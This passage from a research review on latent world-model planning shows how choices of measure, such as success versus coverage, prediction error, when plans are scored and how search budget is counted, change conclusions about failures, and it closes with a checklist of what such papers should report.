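Two reasonable measures can lead to different conclusions about the same change. When Pandya replaced the learned dynamics with a separately trained network that predicts physical positions, the success rate rose by 12.0 points (95% interval 5.7 to 18.3), while average coverage changed by −1.9 points (−4.7 to 1.0). *Search or Scoring?* compared ordinary CEM with a planner that considered only plans ending with the pusher at its goal, using the same DINO-WM network for both. The restricted planner put the block in the right place on 75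 of 96 tasks, compared with 79 for ordinary CEM. When success also required the pusher to be in place, the restricted planner succeeded on 75 tasks and ordinary CEM on 62.

Failure counts and success rates contain the same information but leave different impressions. The new search from Yin and colleagues raised the success rate by six percentage points, which sounds more impressive when reported as removing more than half the failures.

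Prediction error can be the most misleading measure. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps embeddings from all becoming alike, the model's prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, because nearly identical embeddings are easy to predict. But its success rate fell on every task.

In healthy networks, they split the error over K plans from the same start into two parts:

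(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

Here pⱼ is the predicted embedding for plan j, zⱼ is the embedding of its real outcome, and p̄ and z̄ are their averages over all K plans. The first part is the error that every plan shares, and the second is the error in the predicted differences between plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of network and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

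In a separate study, this time with LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues executed the average of the plans that each correction selected. Correcting the shared error, which can change the ranking because the planning cost is a squared distance, worked better on PushT and Reacher. An experimenter could therefore reach different conclusions about which part of the dynamics to repair, depending on whether they measured total error, ranking quality or the results of acting.

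The time at which a planner scores its plans can also change the diagnosis. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026 workshop) studies planners that imagine a long plan but carry out only the beginning before planning again. Suppose a planner imagines 25 steps, carries out five, and scores only the state at step 25. If the goal is five steps away, a plan that waits for 20 steps and then goes there gets a perfect score. After five steps of waiting, the planner may choose to wait again.

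An experimenter who swapped in the true dynamics here would see no improvement and might blame the learned cost. But Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state where the planner would next stop to replan was enough to fix the failures on PushT and TwoRoom. On a harder version of TwoRoom with a misleading route, the best of these costs reached only 26.5% success, while giving the planner intermediate targets raised it to 79–93%.

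Whether replanning appears to help can also depend on how researchers count the search budget. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, a small search solved 12.5% of PushT episodes when the agent planned once and 36.1% when it replanned, but replanning used more search in total. With the same total, planning once solved 70 of 144 episodes (48.6%) and replanning solved 52 (36.1%). *How Much Planning Is Enough?* found that the amount of search needed varied with both the network and the task, so one budget may not be enough for every planner.

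### What a reader needs

To check which component caused a failure, a reader needs:

- results for all four cells at two or more search budgets, or a statement of which cells are missing and why;
- the definition of the "true" reward, and any learned encoder, decoder or value function that remains in a "true" cell;
- the planning horizon, sampling method, starting plan, replanning interval and the time at which the planner scores each plan;
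- the outcome of every episode in every cell, labelled by starting state, source recording and trained network, so that readers can calculate paired intervals for the interaction;
- the tasks left out, with the learned planner's results on them, and whether the test episodes were also training data;
- the comparisons and measures that the researchers chose before seeing the results.
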